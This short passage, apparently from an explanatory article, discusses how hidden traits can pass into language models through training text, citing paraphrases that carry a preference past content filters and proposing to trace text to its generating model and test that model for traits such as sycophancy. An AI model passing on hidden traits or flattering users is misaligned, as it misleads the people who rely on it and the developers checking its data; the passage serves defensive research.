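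Filtering documents by content doesn't prevent hidden influence, as the dolphin paraphrases show, but filtering them by source could. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each piece of text and testing that model for unwanted traits. If it turned out to be sycophantic, the developer could then find and remove everything it had written. Developers can easily keep such a record for text they generate themselves, but for web pages it would usually include only the address.

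Tests of the generating model can miss a trait nobody thought to look for. Methods such as SALVE and STIFLE might catch some such traits before training, but the developer still has to test the finished model, preferably on realistic tasks as well as two-option questions. Further training can also undo a good result, as training on bad financial advice did, so the developer needs to repeat the tests each time.
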